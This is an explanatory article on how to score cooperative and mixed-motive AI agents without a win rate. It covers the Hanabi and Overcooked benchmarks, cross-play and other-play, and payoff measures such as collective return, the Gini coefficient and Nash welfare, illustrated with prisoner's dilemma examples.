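# How to score cooperative and mixed-motive AI agents when there is no win rate

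## Why these agents have no win rate

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions. Agents increasingly act alongside other agents or people whose choices also affect the outcome. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of driverless cars from different makers meeting on the road, and coding software in which models from different companies write a program together. Evaluating such an agent means scoring how well it acts with others.

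Evaluators usually score chess and Go agents by win rate, the share of games the agent wins. A cooperative agent has nobody to beat, and a mixed-motive agent, whose interests only partly conflict with those of others, can beat them and still do badly. Evaluators therefore pair the agent with partners it has not met and measure the outcome. The result depends on which partners they choose and whose rewards they count, so two careful tests can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

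### What a win rate relies on

Researchers describe these situations as games, in which players act and collect numerical rewards. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts games by how the players' rewards relate, a scheme that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero, so whatever one player gains the others lose. In a shared-reward game, all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, each player has its own reward, and the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

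Win rate suits two-player zero-sum games. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, an agent's expected return (its average total reward per game) equals its share of wins minus its share of losses.

A guarantee also stands behind the number. Let $J(\pi,\sigma)$ be the expected return of an agent that follows policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions, against an opponent that follows policy $\sigma$. In a balanced game, where neither side starts with an advantage,

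$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,J(\pi,\sigma)=0.$$

An agent with the maximising policy does not lose on average against any opponent. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traces this result to John von Neumann in 1928 and credits it with the success of self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against itself. In a large game, training only approximates the ideal policy, but developers still have a clear target and can aim at it without knowing anything about future opponents. It also doesn't matter which of several ideal policies the agent finds. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) explains that the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game (sets of policies from which no player gains by departing alone) are interchangeable, so each player can take its part from a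 different equilibrium and lose nothing.

Sharing a reward removes this protection, because a partner's mistake lowers the agent's score as much as its own would. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the zero-sum tree, the agent takes the branch where it can count on 3 points against a perfect player, and it gets 7 because the human errs. In the shared-reward tree, the agent heads for the branch that leads to 8 points if the human also chooses well. The human errs again, and both get 1, the worst result in the tree.

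Worst-case scores can't rank these agents either. Suppose two cooks share a kitchen and neither can finish a dish alone. If one stands still, the other scores zero however skilled it is, so every agent has the same minimum score over all partners. Comparing the two cooks' scores with each other is also uninformative, because they are always equal.

In a mixed-motive game, it is possible to count who came out ahead, but the count is misleading. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the customary payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. A player that always defects beats every cooperator and ties with other defectors, so it never loses and would come first in a ranking by wins. Yet two such players earn only 1 each, while two cooperators earn 3 each.

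The number of players also matters. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres. Bakhtin and colleagues score a drawn game by dividing the square of each player's number of centres by the sum of all seven squares. The scores always add up to one, so the players cannot raise their total, but any two can still gain together at the expense of the other five. DORA, an agent trained by self-play without records of human games, reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. Bakhtin and colleagues report that in the full game it plays poorly with anyone but copies of itself.

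### Two test games

Much of the evidence on cooperative agents comes from two shared-reward games, Hanabi and Overcooked.

Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for every card on the stacks, for a maximum of 25. On each turn a player does one of three things:

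- give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand and costs one of the team's eight information tokens;
- discard a card, which recovers a token;
- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit on a stack.

The game ends when the stacks are complete, when the lives run out, or when each player has taken one more turn after somebody draws the last card. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to tell the players the colour and rank of every card they need. Good teams therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If a partner uses a scarce hint token to point at one red card, that card is probably safe to play.

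Two scoring details affect comparisons of published Hanabi results. First, a team that loses all its lives scores zero under the official rules, but many researchers let it keep the points on the stacks. Bard and colleagues expect this choice to make little difference for agents that trained together, but found that it makes a considerable difference for agents that did not, because they misread each other and lose lives. Second, agents can be compared by their average score or by how often they reach a perfect 25, the closest thing Hanabi has to a win. Bard and colleagues list two hand-written programs, each playing with a copy of itself. FireFlower, which was designed to maximise the chance of a perfect game, reached 25 in 52.6% of its two-player games and SmartBot in 29.6%, but SmartBot had the higher average, 22.99 points against 22.56. Even with fixed partners, success rate and mean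 return can therefore rank agents differently, though both are valid measures.

Carroll and colleagues simplified the video game Overcooked into a version with two cooks in a small kitchen. The cooks place three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. They typically have 400 timesteps to deliver as many soups as they can, and each delivery gives both of them 20 points. The five original layouts test different skills. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly have to keep out of each other's way. Forced Coordination separates them so that neither can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, the fastest method is to pass onions across a counter instead of walking round it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 700 papers that use Overcooked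 to study cooperation with new partners.

With the two games in hand, the basic vocabulary is easy to illustrate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule by which an agent picks an action from what it has observed so far | "If a hint has just marked one card, play that card" |
| Episode | One complete run of the game | One deal of Hanabi, or 400 timesteps in a kitchen |
| Return | The total reward that an agent, or a team with a shared reward, collects in one episode | Nine soups give a return of 180 |
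| Partner | Any other agent or person in the same episode as the agent under test; in mixed-motive games, a "co-player" | The second cook |
| Self-play | Training in which an agent practises only with itself or with the agents that learn beside it | One program learns to move both cooks |
| Convention | An arbitrary way of acting or signalling that works only if the partner shares it | A blue hint means "discard your oldest card" |
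| Best response | The policy that earns the highest return with a given partner | With a cook who only ever carries onions, fetch dishes and serve |
| Held-out partner | A partner that the evaluator keeps out of training and tuning and uses only for the test | A cook from another laboratory, met for the first time on test day |

### Conventions that nobody else knows

The easiest score to collect for a cooperative agent is its self-play score, the return it earns with the partners it trained with. This score is a poor guide to how the agent will do with other partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a lever game. Two players each choose one of ten identical levers, and both earn 1 point if they choose the same one. A pair that trains together settles on one lever and earns 1 point every time. Two players who have not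 trained together match only one time in ten, because nothing in the game favours any lever over the others.

If one of the levers instead gives a reward of only 0.9, it is the only one strangers can tell apart from the rest, so both should choose it and get 0.9. If they each picked at random among the other nine, they would get 1/9 on average, or about 0.11. Self-play avoids the 0.9 lever because the others give 1 when matched. The policy that works with strangers therefore gets a lower self-play score than the nine that do not.

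Real conventions are similar but harder to see. Hu and colleagues examined two Hanabi agents from separate runs of the same training method. One gave a hint of a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other took that hint to mean "play your second card". Agents trained by this method averaged 23.97 points with their own training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues looked at how separately trained agents act when holding an onion just below a pot and facing left. Some policies favoured moving left and others favoured turning to the pot, and either habit is harmless if the partner expects it.

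More computing power does not solve the problem. Bakhtin and colleagues note that an agent that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English, and would be a poor partner for an English speaker however long it trained. Separate training runs can still produce similar agents. When Bard and colleagues trained several Hanabi agents with a method called Rainbow, the agents learned nearly identical strategies, mostly hinting at ranks to show that the newest card was playable. But they played badly with agents trained by a different method, so similarity among agents trained the same way did not mean they could cooperate with others.

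Agents can also fail without a clash of signals. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, a person can stop a trained agent from making progress by leaving plates on several counters. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a study of the game's limits as a test of coordination, describes agents that stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion, although they can perform every step needed to make the next soup. This is probably because their training partners never left plates lying about, so the agents had no practice in such a kitchen.

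A high self-play score shows that an agent can play the game at all, and evaluators use it to screen agents. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) discarded every version of their training program whose agents scored too low with their own partners, then tested the rest with unfamiliar partners. Without this screening, they could not have distinguished poor coordination from an inability to play the game.

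### From pick-up soccer to language models

Game theorists were running tournaments between strategies from different research groups by the 1980s, but the modern line of work starts with Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010). In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, they challenged the field to build an agent that can join unknown but competent teammates without prior agreement, as a soccer player joins a pick-up game abroad. They called this ad hoc teamwork. In 2020 Hu and colleagues posed a stricter problem, zero-shot coordination, in which separate developers may agree on a general training method but nothing else, and their agents must cooperate at the first meeting with no time to learn about each other. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) added mixed-motive games in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, which tests agents among co-players they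 did not meet in training, across more than 80 scenarios. The latest work tests agents built on language models, which can start from a written description of a game instead of millions of practice rounds. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the Melting Pot approach to haggling and labour disputes conducted in text. Hayler and colleagues found that these agents, like earlier ones, can fail to coordinate because they follow different conventions. In a game where one player can signal an animal to the other with a lamp, Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for cat, but in one recorded failure GPT-5.2 read its signal as dog.

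### What the objective must be

Most of the scores that have come out of this work share one form. The evaluator picks a distribution $D$ of partners, a measure of return $J$, and reports the average

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim D}\big[J(\pi,\sigma)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is now the policy of a partner drawn from $D$. In two-player zero-sum games a developer can avoid choosing $D$ by aiming at the worst case. Elsewhere the choice carries most of the meaning, and the question to put to any procedure is what the objective must be for its number to measure it.

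The self-play score suits a developer that supplies every player, such as the maker of a closed fleet of warehouse robots, because it measures the return that developer can expect. Human Hanabi groups that study a written guide together similarly aim to score well with one another. For a robot that will work beside other makers' machines, the self-play score measures the wrong thing. Its mean return with held-out partners is a closer measure, provided that those partners resemble the machines it will meet. If the aim is an agent that people like to play with, a high return may not be enough. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a study of Hanabi, found that agents' scores with other agents were only weak to moderate predictors of which ones people preferred. In mixed-motive games, it is also unclear which return $J$ should measure, because the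 agent's own return and the sum of everyone's returns can rank agents differently.

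## Deciding whose payoff counts

Before averaging over partners in a mixed-motive game, the evaluator must decide whose returns go into the score. Du and colleagues found that studies of these games agree that the players' total return is important. But there is little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, and many measures fit only one game.

### Four numbers from one match

Suppose an episode has $N$ players, player $i$ collects return $R_i$, and the agent under test is player 1. Most reported scores build on four quantities:

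$$\text{own return}=R_1,\qquad \text{partners' return}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq 1}R_i,$$

$$\text{collective return}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i,\qquad G=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|R_i-R_j|}{2N\sum_{i}R_i}.$$

$G$ is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality in economics. It equals the average difference in return between two randomly chosen players, divided by twice the average return. It is 0 when everyone earns the same and $1-1/N$ when one player takes everything, so it cannot exceed 0.5 with two players.

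Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (3 each, 1 each, or 5 and 0), show how much these numbers can differ. The evaluator wants to compare always-defect with tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its co-player's previous move. The test partners are two bots, one that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat.

Always-defect earns 5 points in every round against the cooperating bot. Against the tit-for-tat bot, it wins only the first round, because the bot then retaliates and both earn 1 point in each of the other nine. An agent that plays tit-for-tat cooperates with either bot in every round. The last row below shows two defectors playing each other, which is not part of the test but is included for later use.

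| Match | First player's return | Second player's return | Collective return | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect with always-cooperate | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Always-defect with tit-for-tat | 14 | 9 | 23 | 0.11 |
| Tit-for-tat with always-cooperate | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat with tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Always-defect with always-defect | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

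Always-defect outscores its partner in both matches, and tit-for-tat ties both. If the two partner bots are equally common, always-defect also leads on own return, by 32 to 30. Tit-for-tat leads on collective return, by 60 to 36.5, because its partners average 30 points and always-defect's partners average only 4.5.

### Own return depends on who can be exploited

Own return treats a point taken from a partner as being as good as a point earned with one. How much this matters depends on the partners. If a share $p$ of the bots always cooperate and the rest play tit-for-tat, always-defect has the higher own return when

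$$50p+14(1-p)>30,\quad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{4}{9}.$$

When agents are ranked by their own return, always-defect will come first if most test partners are trusting and last if most retaliate, even though the returns are measured correctly in both cases.

The best-known tournament of this kind had the same payoffs. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for a 200-round prisoner's dilemma and ranked them by total points. Tit-for-tat came first. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) re-scored the 15 entries by matches won. Tit-for-tat dropped to last place with no wins, since it can never outscore the player it copies. The program with the most wins, 12, had come eleventh on points. The two rankings were practically unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10.

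Ranking agents by their own return can also produce different winners under different tournament formats. Rapoport and colleagues kept Axelrod's match scores but split the entries into three groups of five, whose winners met in a final. Across all possible splits, tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments and another program won 30%. In the original format, tit-for-tat had benefited from playing two lower-ranked programs, against which it scored far more points than its closest rivals did.

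Larger tournaments confirm that winning matches and collecting points are different skills. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran 176 strategies against each other 50,000 times. Always-defect typically won about 162 of its 175 matches and ranked in the top two on wins. None of the 15 highest scorers was among the 15 with the most wins, and the top scorer won only about 48 matches. The top 11 scorers had all been trained to maximise their points against some of the same strategies, which partly explains their scores. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

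In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) describe a similar division between "partners", which are generous and reach mutual cooperation, and "rivals", which never let a co-player earn a higher payoff than they do. Partners do well in large populations and rivals in head-to-head matches. Murase and Baek also found strategies that are both partners and rivals.

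With more than two players, an evaluator can look for this dependence by plotting own return against the number of co-players who cooperate. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, drew such plots, called Schelling diagrams, for nine multi-player games. Two of the games recur throughout this literature:

- In Clean Up, players earn points by eating apples, but apples grow only while somebody cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing.
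- In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare never recovers.

A single score based on an agent's own return hides how the better choice between cooperating and defecting depends on what the other players do. In Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three players clean, but once enough players are cleaning, one who only eats earns more than the cleaners. In the open version of Commons Harvest, an agent does better by cooperating if all its co-players cooperate, but better by defecting if some of them defect.

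### Adding payoffs together

Collective return removes the incentive to take points from a partner, unless the taker gains more than the partner loses. It assumes that one player's points are worth as much as another's, which is true in the prisoner's dilemma above only by stipulation. A player's payoffs describe which outcomes it prefers and how strongly, so doubling them all doesn't change how it should play, but it does change the total. If the tested agent's points count double, exploiting the always-cooperate bot yields a collective return of 100 and cooperating with it yields 90, so always-defect now scores higher with that bot. Tit-for-tat still leads when both bots are equally common, and would do so until the agent's points counted 12.75 times as much as its partners'.

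When payoffs share a unit, such as money or minutes of delay, the evaluator can at least defend their sum as a total in that unit. Otherwise the game's designer has decided how much one agent's payoff counts against another's, often without meaning to.

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how raw payoffs can mislead. In its example, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one serves five extra years in every outcome because of a prior conviction. That prisoner serves 5 years at best, while the other serves 3 at worst. Comparing their sentences directly would make the first prisoner look exploited even when it was the one that defected. Demir and colleagues therefore rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 at its worst outcome to 1 at its best, so that mutual cooperation gives both prisoners 0.67. They designed the rescaling for training agents, but an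 evaluator could use it too. It assumes instead that the step from worst to best outcome matters equally to every player, which would be a poor assumption if one player stood to lose a minute and another a year.

Players may also value the same goods differently. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of five agents in Clean Up and gave two of them 2 points per apple instead of 1. Under every training method, those two ate about as many apples as the others and so earned about twice the return. If the apples are shared equally, the Gini coefficient is 0 for apples but 0.17 for returns. Both figures are correct, but an evaluator who reports only one has chosen whether to measure fairness by the goods or by the benefit players get from them.

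Collective return also fails as a general-purpose score because it is always zero in a zero-sum game, as *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) points out. This is one reason Melting Pot's main score is the mean return of the agents under test alone.

### Who receives the total

Even when payoffs are comparable, their sum does not depend on who receives them. In the standard version of Clean Up, with equal apple values, Mohamed and colleagues found that the most productive group collected 1,530 apples, but its poorest member got none. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Another group, trained with an aversion to unequal outcomes, ranks lower by collective return because it collected about 12% fewer apples, but each of its five agents took roughly a fifth of the apples and did a fifth of the work.

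The Gini coefficient would separate these groups, but it ignores how much each group earns in total. In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors who earn 10 each get the same perfect score of 0 as two cooperators who earn 30 each. A group can even improve its coefficient by destroying whatever its richest member has above the rest. The formula also requires non-negative returns. For the two prisoners above, who receive −1 and −6 when both cooperate, it gives −0.36, which is meaningless as a measure of inequality.

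Two other measures combine the size of the total with its distribution. The first is the lowest return in the group. The second is Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' gains together, so that a player with almost nothing pulls the whole product down. Mohamed and colleagues use a version that stays on the scale of the returns:

$$\text{Nash welfare}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1+R_i)\Big)-1\qquad\text{for } R_i\ge 0.$$

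Nash welfare equals the players' average return when they all earn the same. In Clean Up, a group with unequal returns averaged about 300 apples per agent but had a Nash welfare of only 70, while a group with equal returns had a Nash welfare of 270.

Unlike the Gini coefficient, both measures rank mutual cooperation above mutual defection. But they also rank mutual defection, at 10 each, above the match that ends 50 to 0. By the formula above, Nash welfare is 10 for mutual defection and about 6 for the 50–0 match, although the latter has 30 more points in total. An evaluator who chooses either measure is therefore making a value judgment that the 30 extra points don't justify the inequality.

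Nash welfare also requires no exchange rate between players' payoffs if the evaluator multiplies the gains directly, measuring each from the player's worst possible payoff. Doubling one player's payoffs then doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. The version above adds 1 so that a single zero doesn't wipe out the score, but rescaling one player's payoffs can then change the ranking.

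Some evidence suggests that the choice of measure rarely matters. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, each based on a two-player, two-action game. In 90% of scenarios, the same outcomes were best whether measured by the sum of payoffs, the lowest payoff or the Nash product. The exceptions all came from Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way and a clash is the worst result. The paper therefore reports only the sum.

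This agreement covers only symmetric games, in which the two players' payoffs share a scale from the start, and only the best outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, all three measures rank mutual cooperation first, but they disagree about whether one-sided exploitation is better than mutual defection. They can therefore still rank agents differently when those agents fall short of the best outcome, and these are the agents an evaluator most needs to tell apart. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, a 2026 replication, takes a more cautious approach by adding the lowest payoff and the Nash product to a negotiation benchmark that originally reported the sum.

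It also matters whether returns are averaged before or after inequality is measured. Two players who take turns exploiting each other, 50 to 0 in one match and 0 to 50 in the next, have a Gini coefficient of 0.5 in each match and 0 over the pair. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes first, to distinguish turn-taking from fixed roles. In another of their games, some agents must give up reward to pull a lever before the others can leave a room. In every group that learned to escape, the same agents took this loss each time, until the researchers gave the agents a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes. The agents then shared the loss, but collective return fell to about a quarter of the maximum.

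### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

All the measures so far use only the final returns. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, wanted to describe how a group reached its result as well, and proposed four measures that later studies have often reused. They developed them for an early version of Commons Harvest, in which a player can also hit another with a beam that removes it from the game for 25 time steps. For an episode of $T$ steps:

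| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | $U=\mathbb{E}\big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_i R_i\big]$ | Collective return per time step |
| Equality | $E=1-G$ | 1 when all returns are equal |
| Sustainability | $S=\mathbb{E}\big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i\big]$ | The average time at which players collect rewards, where $t_i$ is player $i$'s average |
| Peace | $P=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\big[NT-\sum_i\sum_t I_{i,t}\big]$ | The average number of players in the game at once, where $I_{i,t}=1$ if player $i$ is out at step $t$ |

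Perolat and colleagues tracked these numbers while a group of agents learned, each for its own reward. At first the agents moved at random, and apples stayed plentiful. After about 900 episodes they had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard early in each episode. Sustainability collapsed, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually to slightly above their starting levels, but peace fell steadily. The agents had learned to remove each other from the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment and gave the apples time to grow back.

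Efficiency at the end of training was close to its level at the start, although the group had gone from peaceful wandering to constant conflict. An evaluator who saw only the returns would have missed this change. On maps where walls made it easy to guard a territory, equality also fell, because the first agent to learn to exclude others could keep most of the apples for a long time. The four measures can conflict, so averaging them into one number would hide the differences they are meant to reveal.

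The sustainability and peace metrics depend on the game they were made for. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect rewards, regardless of the rewards' size. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators collect rewards in every round, so their average is 5.5. When always-defect plays tit-for-tat, the defector's average is also 5.5, but tit-for-tat gets nothing in round 1 and something in rounds 2 to 10, so its average is 6. The pair therefore averages 5.75 and scores as more sustainable than the two cooperators.

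Guo and colleagues go further and give each game in SocialJax its own measure of cooperation, arguing that returns cannot fully capture behaviour. For Clean Up they count the cleaned river tiles, and for Commons Harvest the apples left on the map. These counts are easy to interpret, but they measure a means to collective return rather than the return itself. Guo and colleagues report that agents trained to care only about others sometimes left so many apples for one another that they harvested poorly. Agents that ate nothing would keep the Harvest count high while their collective return fell. An evaluator can catch this by checking the count against the return. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds a measure of how unevenly agents share the work for the public good, which would reveal the two overworked cleaners in Mohamed and colleagues'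 most productive group.

Even when developers score agents by collective return, training each agent on it may not produce the highest score. In SocialJax's Clean Up, agents that trained on the group's total reward reached a collective return of about 970. Agents that valued a co-player's reward half as much as their own reached about 1,780, probably because each could tell more easily which of its actions had led to reward. Agents that trained only on their own rewards reached 0.

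### Games that reward only mutual gain

Someone who favors scoring an agent by its own return can reply that the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. In a game where an agent can do well only by finding gains for everyone, its own return is a sufficient score, and evaluators don't have to compare payoffs between players. Smith and colleagues designed their Concordia scenarios on this principle.

The reply is sound if the designer can guarantee a strong condition. Let $A(\pi)$ be the average own return of policy $\pi$ with the test partners, and $B(\pi)$ the average return of those partners. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that a developer might submit, the design must ensure that

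$$A(\pi)>A(\pi')\;\Rightarrow\; B(\pi)\ge B(\pi').$$

The agent that earns the higher return for itself then also has the higher collective return, at any exchange rate between the players' points. With several partners, the condition must hold for each of them, or an agent could raise one partner's return by lowering another's.

The rules of the game alone cannot guarantee this condition, because it also depends on the partners. Suppose the evaluator removes the always-cooperate bot and tests only with tit-for-tat. Always-defect now earns 14 and tit-for-tat 30, as the designer hoped. But an agent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth earns 32 and leaves its partner with 27. To avoid this problem, Axelrod made the number of rounds random in his second tournament, and Harper and colleagues left out strategies that defect on the last round.

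A small share of trusting partners also matters more than the 4/9 threshold suggests, since that figure applies only to an agent that always defects. Another agent might defect in round 1, cooperate in round 2, and then choose its strategy based on what its partner did in round 2. If the partner retaliated, the agent cooperates from then on, and both finish with 29. If the partner did not, the agent defects for the remaining eight rounds and finishes with 48 to the partner's 3. This agent beats tit-for-tat on own return as soon as more than 1 bot in 19 always cooperates. Checking the condition only against simple strategies therefore does not establish that it holds.

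Bargaining is also difficult to score, because ranking agents by their own return puts the hardest bargainer first, even though success requires both sides to gain. Suppose a seller would accept 4 for an item and a buyer would pay up to 10. Any price in between benefits both, and their gains always total 6, but a buyer who pays 5 gains 5 and leaves the seller 1. The designer must either set how the players divide the gain or accept that the score partly measures skill at claiming it.

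Evaluators can at least check the condition for the agents they test by recording every player's return and looking for agents whose own return is high while their partners' is low. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in mixed-motive games, reports several such figures separately, including the share of the greatest possible total that is achieved, the gap between the players' payoffs, and how often an agent exploits a co-player's cooperation. In the test with both bots equally common, always-defect and tit-for-tat earn similar returns of 32 and 30, but always-defect achieves only 61% of the possible total, while tit-for-tat achieves 100%.

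## Cross-play between agents trained separately

The easiest way to get unfamiliar partners for an agent is to run its training program again. Hu and colleagues tested Hanabi agents this way in 2020 and called the test cross-play. They saw it as an easy first screen, because agents that fail with others from the same method are unlikely to succeed with agents from different methods, let alone with people. Cross-play has since become the usual score for zero-shot coordination, but it measures only how well two designers' agents would do together if both had independently used the same training method.

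### Filling in the matrix

For a two-player game, the procedure has four steps:

1. Train $n$ pairs of agents separately with the same method, changing the random seed (the number that sets the program's random choices) each time.
2. Take the first player from run $i$ and the second player from run $j$, for every $i$ and $j$, and let them play enough episodes to estimate their expected return $J_{ij}$.
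3. Enter $J_{ij}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of an $n\times n$ matrix.
4. Average the cells on the diagonal, where agents play with their own training partners, separately from the cells off the diagonal, where they play with strangers.

$$\text{self-play}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}J_{ii},\qquad \text{cross-play}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}$$

In the lever game with nine 1-point levers and one 0.9-point lever, suppose four self-play runs settle on levers 2, 5, 5 and 8.

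| | Run 1 (lever 2) | Run 2 (lever 5) | Run 3 (lever 5) | Run 4 (lever 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The self-play score is 1. Only two of the 12 off-diagonal cells contain a match, so the cross-play score is 0.17. Over many runs it would average 1/9.

Each pair of runs appears twice, with the seats exchanged. The average should include both cells because the seats can require different skills, for example when only one of two cooks can see the recipe. In games with more players, the evaluator fills each seat with an agent from a different run.

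Many papers also report the gap between self-play and cross-play scores as a sign of how much agents rely on private conventions. The gap is useful for diagnosis but is a poor target, because agents that never move also have a gap of zero.

The margin of error must also account for the fact that the cells are not independent measurements. With 12 runs, each agent takes part in 22 of the 132 off-diagonal cells, so one odd agent affects a sixth of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each run in only one pairing when they estimate the error, so 12 runs give six independent pairs. Playing more episodes makes each cell more precise but gives no further information about what other agents the training method might produce.

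### Why strangers should pull the odd lever

Hu and colleagues designed other-play, a training method that directly targets cross-play. It relies on the symmetries of a game, which are relabellings of its states, observations and actions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. For example, swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, as is exchanging colours in Hanabi, where the five colours can be arranged in 120 ways. Two designers who agree on a training method but not on labels cannot make their agents favour the same lever or colour.

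Ordinary self-play maximises $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, the return of two players who learn together. Other-play instead maximises the return with a partner whose labels have been shuffled:

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, $\phi$ is a random one of them, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after relabelling. If both players always pull lever 2, the relabelled partner pulls each of the nine 1-point levers equally often, and the objective is 1/9. The odd lever, which pays 0.9, has no equivalent, so relabelling never changes it, and the objective is 0.9 if both players always pull it. An agent that pulls the odd lever with probability $p$ and otherwise picks among the rest at random gets $0.9p^2+(1-p)^2/9$, which is highest at $p=1$. The odd lever would still be the best choice for strangers if it paid only 0.12,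 since that is more than 1/9.

The proof that this objective suits separately trained agents starts from the fact that relabelling both players in the same way cannot change their return, so shuffling only the partner's labels gives the same average return as shuffling each player's labels independently. Independent shuffling represents two designers who trained the same policy separately, with programs that broke every tie at random. $J_{\text{OP}}$ is therefore the return those designers can expect when their policies play together. Hu and colleagues conclude that neither designer could do better by switching to another learning rule while the other uses other-play.

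In Hanabi, the training program shuffles the colour labels separately for each player before every game. Agents then gain nothing from a convention such as "blue means discard", because the partner may see the blue hint as a red one.

### Twelve Hanabi agents per method

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the strongest training method for Hanabi. They also tried an auxiliary task in which the agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable or can be discarded. They trained 12 agents for each combination, using three seeds for each of four network designs, and every pair played 10,000 games.

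| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores differ by at most 0.16 points, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. The auxiliary task helped more than other-play did, although it was not designed for cross-play. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards.

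The last column shows how much a single run can affect the average. With other-play alone, removing one agent raises the average by three points, so that agent scored only about 0.5 with the other eleven. It is presumably the same agent that was the worst partner for the group's best agent and used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling colours cannot prevent this convention, because it works the same way for every colour.

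An evaluator who drops a bad run hides the failure that cross-play is meant to reveal. A developer may reasonably discard its own bad runs, but that selection is then part of the method, so every simulated developer needs its own batch of runs to select from. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues followed this procedure in *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) with five simulated developers, each of which trained several policies and entered the one with the highest training score.

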